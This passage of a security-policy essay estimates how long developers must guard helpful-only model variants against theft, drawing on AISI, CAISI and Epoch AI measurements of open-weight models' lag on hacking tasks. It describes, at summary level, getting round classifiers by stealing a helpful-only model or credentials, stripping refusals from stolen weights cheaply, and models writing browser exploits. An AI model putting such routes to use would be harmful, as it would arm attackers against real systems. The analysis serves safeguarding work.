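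The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. One of those longer attacks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

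| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI's 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is the range for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it has narrowed. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls might lack hacking skill or might struggle with any long task. It thinks its tests slightly understate what the open models can do, since it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. It also warns against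 applying these results to other fields, such as biology.

These lags compare open models with earlier closed models, so they don't forecast when open models will match the best current ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. On its index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and an open model could take longer than 3.4 months to reach that.

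Epoch AI's own data are another reason for caution about the four-month lag. The average gap in its May study was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, about twice that lag. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch put Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, at 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

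### One dangerous skill at a time

In the same month as AISI's comparison, AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on writing exploits. The Decoder reports that they used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, and K3 averaged 32.2 percent. K3 produced no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, compared with 20 for the American models. K3 was still better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

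The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. A model trained on another model's answers would learn little about exploits if classifiers had blocked the answers about them. If so, stealing a helpful-only model, or using one through stolen credentials, would give a distiller the missing answers. The theft could then shorten the lag for everyone by helping somebody train a better open model.

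The result also depends on which part of hacking a test measures. On October 29, Epoch AI published a study in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than having to find the flaw first, because the fix shows the attacker where it is.

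Closed models can also gain a skill suddenly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for attackers. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

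The result does not show that these models could do the same to a real company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But on this task, a stolen helpful-only copy of Astra would be much more useful than one of Sol. Someone who knew when an open model would match Sol would still not know when one would match Astra.

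An open model could also match a closed one in general ability but lack a dangerous skill because its developer filtered the training data, as Moonshot says it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The better open-weight developers become at such filtering, the longer a closed variant that has the skill will be worth stealing.

### A timeline

The three events can be combined into one date:

$$E = \min\left(D,\; P,\; \max_f M_f\right)$$

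*E* is the month in which protection can end, and *D* is the month in which the developer deletes the variant. *P* is the month in which the released model becomes public, and counts only if the variant has nothing the released model lacks. *M* is the month in which a downloadable model matches the variant in a dangerous field *f*, such as biology or hacking. The formula uses the latest *M* across these fields because a thief would want the variant for any field in which it is still ahead.

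Suppose a developer finishes a helpful-only version in month 0 and, after testing, releases the product in month 2. Suppose also that the model can do something new, like the attack on Zero Energy, and that an open model takes 12 months to match it. The lags above are measured from the closed model's release, so the open model matches it in month 14. The two months of testing, the 12-month lag and the retirement date are all invented.

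| Month | What happens | Effect on the helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer finishes it | Protection must already be in place |
| 2 | The product goes on sale | None |
| 6 | An open model matches it on a general index | Exempt from the Code if only averages count |
| 8 to 9 | An open model matches its average hacking ability | Still ahead in the new skill |
| 14 | An open model matches the new skill | Protection can end if no other dangerous field is ahead |
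| 18 | The developer retires the product | None |

A developer that relied on the general index would relax its protections in month 6, eight months too early. The right date would be even later if the lag were longer in biology than in hacking, but none of these studies measures the lag in biology.

The harm a theft could do also shrinks over the period. A thief who took the variant in month 1 would have the new skill 13 months before anyone could download it, while a theft in month 13 would give a lead of only one month. Protection therefore matters most in the early months, which include the period before release, when testers inside and outside the company are using the variant.

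The end date for protection applies to only one variant. If a developer produced a new generation every four months and each needed 14 months of protection, it would always have three or four generations to guard, even though its duty to protect each one would end.

### Why retirement does not settle it

A developer may replace its product within a few months, while the old model is still more capable than every open model. The developer may also keep the helpful-only version after retiring the product, for comparison with newer models or for an audit.

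The EU's Code (Samwald and colleagues) adds reasons to keep variants while the product is on sale. It requires companies to update their report on a model if, for example, better test methods cast doubt on the original assessment. Companies must also send an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. To retest an old model with better methods, a company would need a version that does not refuse, so it would have to keep one or build another.

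Researchers use old variants too. Anthropic Fellows researchers studying side effects tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. So at least six months after Sonnet 4's release, Anthropic either still had a helpful-only version of it or could still make one.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model "deployed for significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Running old models for the public is expensive. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Storing the weights costs much less than running the models.

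The commitment does not mention helpful-only versions. An internal model that many employees use, such as Model 2, would probably qualify as significant internal use. A snapshot that a small testing team used for a few weeks probably would not, so Anthropic seems free to delete or keep it.

Even so, the promise affects how long helpful-only versions matter. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and will keep its weights in storage. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes it as the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Opus 3 dates from early 2024, and open-weight models have almost certainly overtaken it, so a thief would gain little by taking it. Stealing the weights of a model that Anthropic retired while it was still ahead of open-weight models would be more serious. The thief could remove the refusals even if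 Anthropic had deleted its helpful-only copy.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests committing to have others take over the weights until it is safe to release them. He wants the models to survive, but keeping them secure raises the same problem. If an AI company failed while its newest variants were still ahead of the open models, someone would have to keep guarding them or make sure that every copy was destroyed.

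### What deletion achieves

As long as the released weights remain, deleting a helpful-only copy removes one place to steal from but not the ability. Deletion achieves more if the variant held something that the remaining weights lack:

| Variant | What a thief would need to rebuild it | What deleting it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only copy of a model with the dangerous knowledge | The released weights and a few hundred dollars | Removes one copy |
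| Version trained to be as dangerous as possible | The released weights, expert data and perhaps millions of dollars | Removes any extra skill, if the training data goes too |
| Unfiltered twin of a filtered model | Dangerous material and long retraining, or a new pretraining run | Removes most of the dangerous ability from the company |
| Snapshot that did better than the released model at a dangerous task | Further training, with no certainty of the same result | Removes the difference |

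Deleting the unfiltered twin works only if nothing else can replace it. A base model from the same unfiltered training run would still hold the knowledge, as would the removable part of a model built with selective gradient masking. The developer would have to delete those too, and might be unwilling to give up a base model that was expensive to train.

The timing of deletion also matters. If the developer in the timeline deleted its helpful-only version in month 3, after the first tests, it would have one less copy to guard for the next 11 months, though the released weights would still need protection until month 14. Deleting it in month 24 would add no security, because anyone could have downloaded an equally dangerous model since month 14.
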